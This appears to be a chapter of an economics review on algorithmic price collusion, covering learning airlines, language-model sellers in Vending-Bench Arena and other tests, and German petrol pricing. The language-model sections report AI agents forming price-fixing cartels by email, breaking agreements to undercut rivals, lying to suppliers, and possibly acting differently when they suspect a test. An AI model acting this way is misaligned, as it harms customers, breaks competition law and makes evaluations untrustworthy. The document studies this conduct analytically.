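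## Airline seats with limited stock and a departure date

The Q-learning sellers in the 2020 experiment could always respond to a price cut in a later period, and they never ran out of goods. An airline, by contrast, has a fixed number of seats on each flight, and selling ends at departure, when any empty seat becomes worthless. Both limits could make high prices harder to sustain. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with two learning airlines that sell seats for the same route and day.

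### The market until departure

Each airline starts with 8,800 seats and sells them over 20 periods, or 440 per period. In every period, 1,000 potential customers arrive. Only the ratio of seats to customers matters, so the number of seats can exceed the capacity of any real aircraft. When the flight departs, a new selling season begins with full stock.

The state at the start of period $t$ consists of both airlines' last prices and both remaining stocks:

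$$s_t=(p_{1,t-1},\,p_{2,t-1},\,x_{1,t},\,x_{2,t})$$

Both airlines then set new prices at the same moment. The logit formula of the standard test market gives airline $i$'s share of customers, $d_{i,t}$, and its sales are the lesser of demand and stock:

$$q_{i,t}=\min\bigl(\lfloor 1000\,d_{i,t}\rfloor,\;x_{i,t}\bigr)$$

The brackets mean rounding down to whole seats. The airline earns its price minus a cost of 1 on each seat it sells, and tries to maximise its total profit for the season.

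When one airline sells out, the formula drops it from the customers' choices. If airlines A and B both charge 1.70, each sells 434 seats per period, but A sells 768 at the same price if B has no seats left. A therefore gains when B sells out early.

### Why collusion should unravel

Suppose that stock is unlimited and the season has 20 periods. In period 20, neither seller has to fear a later response, so both charge the competitive price of 1.47. The threat of a price war in period 20 can't deter a seller from undercutting the monopoly price of 1.93 in period 19, because both will charge 1.47 in period 20 anyway. Both therefore charge 1.47 in period 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

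This argument, called backward induction, allows only threats that a seller would want to carry out when the time came. Limited stock complicates it, because early prices affect how many seats are left later. There is still no period after the last one in which to punish anyone.

But a seller loses little by ignoring the argument. If two sellers charge the monopoly price all season, and each would answer a cut with the competitive price, a seller does best to undercut only in the last period, which raises its profit for the season by 1.1%. Radner showed in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980, reprinted in a collection edited by Daughety) that firms satisfied with nearly the profit of a best response can keep a cartel going for any given time, if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. A learning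 program has to discover the 1.1% gain by trial and error. Its rival then has to discover that undercutting one period earlier has become profitable, and so on back to the first period.

People seem to learn this slowly too. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on. The first defection came earlier as players gained experience, but in simulations based on their learning, some cooperation could survive even after very many games.

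The state used by the airlines' programs does not include earlier seasons, but what the programs learned in those seasons shapes their policies. Friedrich and colleagues therefore expect collusion to arise either within a season, as the airlines raise prices step by step in response to each other, or over many seasons, as they learn to start each season with high prices.

### How scarce seats raise the competitive price

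An airline gains nothing by attracting customers it has no seats for. With 440 seats per period, it can undercut only until it expects to fill the plane, so competition stops at a higher price than in a market with unlimited stock. These prices follow from the demand formula:

| Seats per period, each airline | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| 471 or more | 1.47 | 1.925 |
| 460 | 1.56 | 1.925 |
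| 440 | 1.68 | 1.925 |
| 400 | 1.83 | 1.925 |
| 380 | 1.89 | 1.925 |
| 365 | 1.92 | 1.925 |
| 340 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Each airline sells 365 seats per period at the monopoly price, so a stock of 440 does not affect that price. With 365 seats or fewer, competitors and a monopolist both charge the price that just fills the planes, so collusion would not raise it.

Friedrich and colleagues report a competitive price of 1.693 for 440 seats, but their demand formula gives sales of 436 at that price and 440 at 1.675. Their collusion scores use 1.693.

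Scarcity also reduces the gain from colluding. With 440 seats per period, moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises profit by only 12%, compared with 51% in the standard market.

### Computing an equilibrium for a whole season

No simple formula gives the competitive prices for a full season, so Friedrich and colleagues compute them numerically. They imagine that each airline commits to a list of 20 prices before the season starts. Given its rival's list, airline $i$ solves

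$$\max_{p_{i,1},\dots,p_{i,20}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{20}(p_{i,t}-1)\lfloor 1000\,d_{i,t}\rfloor\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^{20}\lfloor 1000\,d_{i,t}\rfloor\le 8800$$

The computer starts with a guess for both airlines' price lists, finds one airline's best list against the other's, then does the same for the other airline, and repeats this until the lists stop changing. In a one-period version with 440 seats, if the first rival price is 1.925, the best replies are 1.85, 1.80, 1.77 and 1.74, and they keep falling towards 1.675. Each step of the full problem can have several local peaks, so Friedrich and colleagues run the solver from several starting points. For the monopoly benchmark, a single optimiser chooses both lists. The competitive and monopoly solutions each repeat one price 20 times.

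Game theorists call an equilibrium "open-loop" when the firms set their price paths in advance. According to *Competitive Robust Dynamic Pricing in Continuous Time with Fixed Inventories* (2012), Gallego and Hu proved in 2009 that a related model of firms with perishable stock has exactly one such equilibrium.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that their price lists are also a Nash equilibrium of the full game, in which airlines can react to each other. But in their proof they calculate demand as if both airlines always had seats, which leaves out the customers who switch when one sells out. Suppose B charges 1.693 all season. If A does the same, it earns 6,043. If A charges 1.81 instead, B sells 521 seats per period and runs out in period 17. A is then the only seller for the last three periods and earns 6,144, or 1.7% more. The price lists are therefore only approximately an equilibrium of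 the full game.

Betancourt, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Price Competition with Capacity Constraints*, model this incentive with customers who arrive at random. They find that competition softens most when the firm with the fewest remaining seats makes a sale. Its rivals therefore charge relatively high prices to help it sell out first. An airline that raises its price may be seeking a future advantage over its rival instead of cooperating with it.

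### The collusion index

Friedrich and colleagues average each airline's profit gain over the periods of a season, using the competitive and monopoly benchmarks for limited stock, and combine the two airlines' gains into one index:

$$\Delta=\left(\frac{\sqrt{\Delta_1}+\sqrt{\Delta_2}}{2}\right)^2$$

For a negative gain, the index uses minus the square root of the absolute value. The index penalises unequal outcomes. With an average gain of 0.1, gains of 0.1 and 0.1 give an index of 0.10, gains of 0 and 0.2 give 0.05, and gains of −0.1 and 0.3 give about 0.01. An airline that profits by undercutting its rival therefore adds less to the index than it would to an average.

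Scores on this index are not comparable with those from markets with unlimited stock, because scarcity raises the zero point. If both airlines charged a constant 1.75, they would score about 0.43 here, but the same profit would score about 0.82 in the standard market. Friedrich and colleagues interpret their lower scores as a sign that collusion is harder in a more complex market, but the higher zero point could explain much of the difference.

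Most of the 15 allowed prices, which run from 1.65 to 1.97, are above the competitive price, so airlines that picked among them at random would have an average profit gain of about 0.48. Their collusion index would be lower, because random prices divide profits unevenly within a season, but a moderately positive index still does not prove coordination.

### What the airlines learned

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of airlines with PPO for 1,000 seasons and 100 pairs with deep Q-learning for 50,000. With one departure a day, 1,000 seasons would take almost three years and 50,000 would take 137 years. Over the last tenth of training, the index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for deep Q-learning.

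With both algorithms, prices first fell to about the competitive level, then slowly rose together before levelling off. While the airlines were still exploring by choosing many prices at random, neither could learn how the other would respond to a price, and undercutting looked best. As they explored less and their behaviour became more predictable, they began to collude. This pattern is better evidence of learned coordination than the final scores, because airlines that kept choosing at random would not have passed through a competitive phase first. The same pattern appeared when deep Q-learning airlines could choose prices as low as 1.47.

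PPO also scored higher than deep Q-learning in Deng and colleagues' comparison, but only when capacity was limited. In their earlier paper, *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, every algorithm reached collusive prices in the limited-capacity market. Limited capacity may therefore change which algorithm colludes most, although the two groups' markets and training settings differ in other ways.

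Within a season, deep Q-learning airlines raised their prices over the first periods, kept them up, and then both defected shortly before departure. PPO airlines started at high prices and gradually undercut each other, but their prices were still collusive at departure.

The late defection suggests that the deep Q-learning airlines had learned only the last steps of backward induction. It may also reflect unsold seats. An airline that charged the monopoly price for 19 periods would still have 1,865 seats left for the last one, far more than it could sell. Scarcity would no longer discourage undercutting, and the airline would have reason to cut its price even without a rival. The defection resembles that of Embrey and colleagues' human players, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report that it spread to earlier periods. The level of collusion remained stable even when they extended training.

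Hiding information from the airlines made only a modest difference:

| Version | Index, PPO | Index, deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Rival's remaining seats hidden | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Current period hidden | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Hiding the current period from the airlines lowered the collusion index, which suggests that knowing the departure date was not the main obstacle to collusion. The test was incomplete because the airlines could still estimate the time from their remaining seats.

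### A forced price cut

To see what kept prices up, Friedrich and colleagues forced one deep Q-learning airline to cut its price to the competitive level for one period, either period 1 or period 9. The rival lowered its own price slightly, and both airlines soon returned to their usual prices. The airline that made the cut broke even on it over the whole season, and its rival lost about 0.2% of its profit.

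They also mapped how an airline responds to every pair of previous prices. When its rival cut its price, the airline always charged less than it had before. After cutting its own price, it returned to the old price or a higher one in mid-season, but cut again near the start and end of the season, as if expecting a price war. If both airlines start near the competitive price, these responses raise their prices together to about 1.81.

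Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the airlines maintain collusion through rewards and punishments. The forced price cut is only weak evidence for this, because an airline that breaks even on a cut has no reason to make it but no strong reason to avoid it. As in the tests of Q-learning sellers, a one-period cut also gives little evidence about longer plans for undercutting. PPO airlines seemed to punish price cuts even less.

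Deep Q-learning airlines with unlimited stock responded more strongly to a forced cut. They also started each season at collusive prices, and their collusion kept increasing throughout training. They still defected near the end.

### Learning rate, stock and length of season

Friedrich and colleagues then changed one setting at a time and trained 40 pairs for each value. Besides the index, they measured the average gap between the two airlines' prices as a share of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices, a measure adapted from *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a pair as converged if this share is below 0.2, which corresponds to a price gap of less than about 0.05. The measure shows whether the airlines charge similar prices, but not whether their policies have stopped changing or are best responses. Two airlines whose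 prices rose and fell together would still count as converged.

With low learning rates, the airlines' prices were closer together and more competitive. Slow learners still found the competitive price early in training, but they less often raised prices together later. High learning rates did not reliably increase collusion, because a fast learner also overreacts to its rival's random prices. Moderate changes to the learning rate made little difference.

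Airlines with fewer seats also had more similar prices and a lower index. Friedrich and colleagues explain this by comparing the pairs of prices that earn each airline the most. Each airline earns the most when it undercuts the other, so they collude only if they raise their prices together. When stock is scarce, the competitive and monopoly prices are close together, so the 15 allowed prices cover a narrower range in smaller steps. The two airlines' most profitable price pairs are then more steps apart.

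A market with a lower index can have more expensive tickets, however. With 380 seats per period, the price in a market that scores as perfectly competitive is 1.89. With 440 seats, airlines that charge a constant price of 1.75 score 0.43.

**Length of season.** Collusion increased with the number of periods, and deep Q-learning airlines' prices became less alike. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater opportunity for punishment. Embrey and colleagues suggest another reason, that longer games make cooperation more valuable without changing the risk of being the first victim of a defection. When they lengthened the game but kept the value of cooperation constant, players' cooperation in the first round hardly changed.

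### When unstable learning protects buyers

A PPO airline normally learns from one season at a time. In another experiment, Friedrich and colleagues had each airline learn from a large batch of seasons, all played in parallel against the same rival but with different random draws. Developers often do this to speed up training. Prices quickly fell to the competitive level and never rose again. After training, the airlines competed, though imperfectly, for the whole season.

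Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to instability in what each airline was trying to learn. PPO draws prices at random from its policy, so the parallel seasons all unfold differently. In their view, an airline cannot infer its rival's underlying policy from such varied seasons, and learns only which prices are profitable against an unpredictable opponent.

Competing is sensible for A if B's next price does not depend on A's current one, because A then cannot encourage B to raise its price or provoke it by undercutting. Only A's present sales and remaining seats matter. If B picks prices from the list at random, A does best to charge about 1.77, which just fills its plane. If B then adapts in the same way, the best price falls further, as in the sequence of best replies that leads down to 1.675.

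A target that keeps changing only hurts a lone seller, but it can protect buyers when two sellers learn together. Each seller has to learn how the other responds before it can profit from competing less. If those responses never become predictable, the sellers may keep competing.

The experiment does not establish that instability was the cause. A larger batch usually gives a learner a more accurate picture of its rival's current behaviour, so the airlines may have competed because they could better estimate the gains from undercutting. Averaging over many seasons also reduces the effect of a single season in which both airlines happened to charge high prices. Friedrich and colleagues did not measure how stable the targets were, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

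Their other tests gave mixed results. PPO airlines colluded less when each batch was split into more, smaller parts, which makes each update noisier. They colluded more when they trained for longer on the same batch, which lets an airline fit its policy more closely to its rival's. Both results fit the explanation. But deep Q-learning airlines colluded more with a larger replay buffer, even though its records were more out of date and the two airlines' prices became less alike. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a large buffer makes a single price cut by the rival less likely to enter the next update. Outdated experience can therefore help collusion by making an airline slower to retaliate.

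Real airlines may already have something like parallel seasons, because two airlines often compete on many routes and dates at once. Friedrich and colleagues treated each flight as a separate market and did not test whether learning from many flights together would have the same effect. An airline would also have a reason to change its training method if it noticed the method was lowering its profits.

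### Identical airlines and predictable demand

The two airlines have the same costs, quality and learning algorithm, which makes it easier for them to settle on similar prices. Small differences in stock did not prevent collusion. When one PPO airline had 400 seats per period and the other 440, the index was 0.44, and the airline with fewer seats charged more. Differences between algorithms may matter more. Deng and colleagues found that high prices were less likely when a PPO seller faced a deep Q-learning seller, although the markets they studied had no deadline.

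The policies also respond only to the latest prices, and Friedrich and colleagues leave longer memories to future work. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) proves that, for a different learning method, a longer public record of past play does not reduce the paper's belief-based measure of collusion. That method requires firms to know the model of the market and to restart their learning in a coordinated way, and the proof does not cover markets with a final period.

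Because demand in the airline market is completely predictable, an airline that sells fewer seats than expected can infer exactly what its rival charged, even without seeing the price. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) examines Q-learning sellers whose demand varies. If both sellers observe the changes in demand, they still collude, but they charge less when demand is strong because undercutting is then more profitable. If only one observes them, the other mistakes its lower prices for defection, and the resulting price wars lower prices whether demand is strong or weak. Airlines that forecast demand differently might misread each other's price cuts in the same way.

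Uncertain demand also affects whether higher prices harm passengers. *Dynamic Price Competition*, by Betancourt and colleagues, shows that competing firms can sell their seats too cheaply and too early, leaving none for later customers who value them more. Firms and customers could then both gain if the firms committed to higher prices. In the paper's model this requires uncertain demand, so it cannot happen in the airline experiment, which has none. The paper also estimates the effect using daily prices and bookings from competing US airlines. Compared with the competitive equilibrium, pricing rules modelled on those of a large airline raised revenue by 4–5% and consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, by 3%.

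The airlines cannot add or remove seats either. A real airline can switch to a larger aircraft, overbook, or resell cancelled seats, and a shop can reorder. A seller that could restock would no longer be limited by the seats it started with, so the competitive price could fall back towards 1.47 and undercutting would be more profitable. It could threaten its rival with extra stock as well as lower prices.

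## Language models running competing shops

The airlines' programs in Friedrich and colleagues' market could not write to each other and learned about price cuts only by trying them. A firm can now have a shop run by a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Such a model can discuss price wars and cartels before its first sale. In tests with several of these sellers in one market, some agreed on prices by email, and others reached high prices without communicating.

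### Adapting through context

Unlike the earlier learners, a language model that runs a shop usually keeps the same weights for the whole test. It adapts through its context, the text it receives before each decision. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $h_t$ for the text in period $t$, the seller draws its price from

$$p_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid h_t)$$

and only $h_t$ changes from one period to the next.

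In Lee's experiment, the text consists of fixed instructions, a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes the model wrote in the previous round, one on its plan and one on what it has learned. The table shows all sellers' prices but only the model's own sales and profit. The model replies with a price and two new notes of at most 40 words each. Anything that happened more than 20 rounds ago is lost unless the model keeps copying it into its notes.

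A language model seller with fixed weights follows a fixed rule for responding to past events. Its rivals would face a stationary environment if they could read the notes it keeps, but they can't. Suppose two markets have had identical prices for 20 rounds. In one, a rival's notes contain a plan to match any price cut, and in the other, a plan to hold the price at 2.10 regardless. A price cut will have different consequences in the two markets, but the seller considering it can't tell which market it is in. The rival's behaviour changes as its notes change, even though no reinforcement learning takes place in the market.

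A model's provider can also replace it. Lee collected half the data on one day and half on the next, and could not rule out that a provider had changed its model in between. If a firm's pricing service switches to a new version, the firm's policy changes suddenly, without warning to its rivals.

Language models settle much faster than the earlier learners. Markets with four Claude sellers settled on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds, whereas the Q-learners of 2020 needed hundreds of thousands of periods. But convergence means less for language models, because their underlying policy never changes and only the prices and notes can settle.

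### Vending machines at the same location

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, tests how well a model runs a business. The model gets $500 and one simulated year with a vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves goods from storage to the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Sales depend on the price, the weekday, the season and the weather. Suppliers may overcharge, deliveries may come late, and customers may demand refunds. The model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Any stock left at that point is worth nothing, so the model faces the same conflict between protecting its margin and clearing its stock as the shop with two weeks to sell its goods.

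A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a run. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, its context holds only 69,000 tokens, about a thousandth of what it writes over the year. The system trims the context automatically, and the model relies on notes and reminders for the rest. Petersson (2025) tested models on the first version of the test, *Vending-Bench*, and found that every model had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in loops. These failures had no clear connection with when the context filled up.

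Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several models each run a machine at the same location. Andon Labs scores each model separately, but the models can email and trade with each other. This gives them far more ways to affect each other than sellers in the standard test market have. A model can cut its price, sell stock to a rival, or propose a deal.

Claude World reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, into a price-fixing cartel. According to a summary of Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" The final balances Futurism gives, just over $8,000 for Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, are averages from runs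 without competitors, so they do not measure what the cartel was worth.

Collusion by email is explicit rather than tacit, because one seller proposes a price and the others accept it in writing, as managers in a cartel would. The emails establish that there was an agreement, but researchers still have to check whether the sellers kept to it and whether it raised their profits.

### A price floor that one seller undercut by a cent

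In July 2026, Andon Labs put three newer models in the Arena: Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models knew that their competitors were AI systems, but each used a human pseudonym, so none knew which model it was writing to.

All three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

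Suppose every customer buys the cheapest bottle, and sellers with the same price share customers equally. When all three charge $2.15, each earns $0.65 from a third of the customers, or about $0.22 per customer at the location. If Sol alone cuts its price to $2.14, it earns $0.64 from every customer, which almost triples its profit until the others respond. Because of the agreement, each seller also knew what its rivals would charge, so it could undercut them by the smallest possible amount.

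Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalise or disqualify Opus. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did. The sellers could therefore enforce an agreement only through their own prices and trades.

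Prices were still above the competitive level just after the agreement was broken. Sol's cut had a large effect on who sold the water but barely changed what customers paid. At $2.14, a bottle still cost them 43% more than the sellers had paid for it. If the bottles were interchangeable and stock was plentiful, full competition would have pushed the price towards $1.50.

The models often broke their agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

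According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) ranks Opus 5 first, but it uses the model's average from runs without competitors, $11,182.

Two months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Comparing each model's Arena balance with what it earned alone gives a rough idea of whether the July agreements paid:

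| Model | Balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Arena as share of alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% |

The July sellers did not keep a larger share of their solo earnings than the September sellers, as they should have if the agreements had worked well. Opus 5, which proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games, kept the smallest share of the five. The comparison is crude because the rivals differed and a balance also reflects purchasing costs and refunds, but it gives no sign that the agreements made their members richer.

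Claude's willingness to collude has risen and fallen between versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Fable 5 initiated price collusion in the Arena when neither of its rivals did, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 colluded in every game. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, although it still lied to suppliers about competing quotes. A shop whose rival upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would face a very different competitor.

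### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game that compares sellers that can write to each other with sellers that can't, which helps show whether removing the channel is enough to stop collusion. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost all of them the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

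In one version, the agents had a private channel. In round 1, one agent pointed out that they all paid a wholesale price of 10, warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the other version, they had no direct channel and could see each other's prices only on a public listings board. They matched one another's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion.

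The first result is clear evidence of explicit collusion, but the second is harder to interpret. Sellers with identical goods and costs also charge identical prices when they compete hard, because nobody can sell above the lowest price. Matching at 10.01 would be a sign of competition, while matching at 15 would suggest tacit collusion. Anthropic does not publish the prices or the number of runs, so its account shows that the agents followed each other's prices but not how much customers overpaid.

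Anthropic's explanation is that copies of a model tend to act alike. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Similar sellers may easily find a common high price, but they may also abandon it together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

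### Four models in the standard market

Lee tested whether sellers need to be alike, in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices are known. Four sellers competed under logit demand for 200 rounds without communicating. Each used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash, their providers' cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee instructed the sellers to maximise long-run profit and gave them the unit cost of 1 and the allowed prices, from 0 to 5. The instructions did not include the demand formula or mention coordination or undercutting.

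The competitive price in this market is 1.33, and the monopoly price is 2.05. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to about 0.36 by undercutting them at 1.60.

Lee ran 11 market compositions 20 times each: four with a single model, six with two models running two sellers each, and one with all four models. The profit gains and prices are averages over the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds contained a noticeable price change.

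| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Profit gain of each model | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | Gemini 0.88, Claude 0.95 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | Gemini 0.59, DeepSeek 0.87 | 14 |
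| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | Claude 0.27, DeepSeek 0.39 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | GPT −0.48, DeepSeek 0.26 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 | 5 |

In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted far above the monopoly level and drove customers away, so the sellers' score of −0.15 does not mean that they competed. Customers in the GPT-only and Gemini-only markets were on average worse off than they would have been under a monopoly.

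Some Gemini sellers also got stuck. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and in a few runs with four Gemini sellers, none changed its price. Each then earned 0.034, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned 0.54, about sixteen times as much. The sellers' notes nevertheless describe this as a stable equilibrium that no firm has reason to leave. Lee counts four such runs but also writes that 18 of the 20 Gemini-only runs earned well above the competitive profit, so there can have been at most two.

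### Prices that fall and then stop

Claude and Gemini sellers opened at 2.50 and 3.00, above the monopoly price, and lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds. Their prices then stayed almost constant, whereas the learning airlines' prices fell and then climbed. After the first 30 rounds, Claude changed its price in 3% of rounds and Gemini in 8%. The level at which prices settled largely determined how much customers paid.

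After round 30, Gemini sellers responded to a rival's new undercut by lowering their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. In the first 30 rounds, both had responded to about half of such cuts. Prices apparently stayed high because few sellers kept undercutting, not because undercutting was reliably punished, which resembles the sceptics' account of the Q-learning results. However, Lee's figures come from undercuts that happened to occur, and a test with forced price cuts or best responses against each model would be stronger.

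The sellers' words are poor evidence of whether they colluded. About a fifth of Claude's and Gemini's notes contain a form of the word "collude". But DeepSeek's sellers described the point where they settled as tacit collusion even in the half of their uniform markets that ended near the competitive price.

### Who profits when the models differ

Mixed markets averaged a profit gain of 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Sellers do not have to be alike to charge high prices, since the most profitable market combined Gemini and Claude. Which models were combined mattered more than whether the market was mixed. DeepSeek and Gemini together gained 0.73, well above their average of 0.48 in uniform markets, whereas DeepSeek and Claude gained 0.33, against an average of 0.52. Lee attributes this to Gemini's high opening price, which leaves prices higher when the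 sellers stop adjusting them.

These effects are less certain than the differences between the uniform markets. None of the seven mixing effects remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, though the drop in the market with all four models remains significant in a second test. The Gemini and GPT market averaged 0.05 on the first day of the experiment and 0.65 on the second, with ten runs on each day.

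The evidence on stability is much stronger. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. GPT sellers kept shifting their prices slightly towards those of their rivals. The rivals treated each shift as a signal and reacted, and the GPT sellers reacted in turn, so one kind of seller was enough to keep the environment changing for all the others.

In the markets with two models, the seller that held the price up earned less than the one that followed it. Gemini charged 1.85 on average when paired with DeepSeek, which charged 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives Gemini a profit of 0.167 and DeepSeek 0.197, because customers shift to the cheaper product. The gap persists because Gemini rarely responds. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee writes that the same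 order holds when all four models compete, but in that market Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

This matches the older theory of price leadership, in which the leader sets a high price and loses sales to followers who charge a little less. But the leader does badly only in comparison with the followers. Gemini's sellers scored 0.59 beside DeepSeek's, while DeepSeek's sellers scored just 0.24 among themselves. Both firms can gain when one leads, but each would prefer that the other did. Lee always changed two sellers at once, so it is unclear whether a single firm would profit from switching to Gemini.

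### Profit-only instructions and simulated customers

All these sellers were told to pursue profit, and Andon Labs told its models that nothing else would count. A real shopkeeper also has to worry about customers who don't come back, and about who would be liable for a price agreement. The tests therefore measure what the models do when nobody mentions those concerns. Small changes in the instructions may matter a great deal. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in wording affected how far prices rose, and Lee took the prompt and memory design from that experiment.

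Opus 5 joined a cartel in all six games, which is enough to show that it did so readily, but six games are too few to establish that Sol is the better shopkeeper. The two finished about $400 apart in July, while Andon Labs reports a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5's average balance when it ran a machine alone. Lee's 20 runs per market estimate averages better, but they cover only four small models, one prompt and one demand formula, and more runs of the same models would not show how larger ones behave.

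The models may also have recognised that the markets were not real. Vending Times reports that Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, considers this unclear. Lee's instructions even call the market a "game" with "rounds". A model that believes the market is not real might collude more freely because no customer is harmed, or behave better because it suspects a test. Opus 5.5's refusals could therefore reflect a lasting change in its behaviour or more caution when it thinks it is being observed, and its Arena record is consistent with both.

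Success with simulated customers also does not automatically carry over to real ones. In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models start businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Starting a business in three days is harder than running a vending machine for a year, and these businesses sold different things, so the models had no common market in which to fix prices.

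## Real markets, the law and proposed remedies

Researchers can calculate the competitive price and inspect every seller's program in a simulated market, but usually not in a real one. Firms also rarely announce that they have started using pricing software. Economists therefore have to infer who uses it, and with what effect, largely from prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations are easier to study than most sellers because a disclosure rule makes their prices public. According to trade publications, AI-based pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to estimate how the software affected margins. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title.

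The study tracked four measures at each station: how many times its price changed in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals' price changes, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. It then identified the week in which each measure changed most sharply. A station was classified as an adopter of the software if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

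Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not. A station in a growing suburb might buy it and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help pay for new technology. The method fails if brands made other margin-raising changes at the same time.

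Adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise if only some of them adopted. If all did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Better demand forecasts alone would not easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped monopolists and lone adopters. The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern, since an early version by Assad put the average increase at 9% and the increase in two-station markets at 28%.

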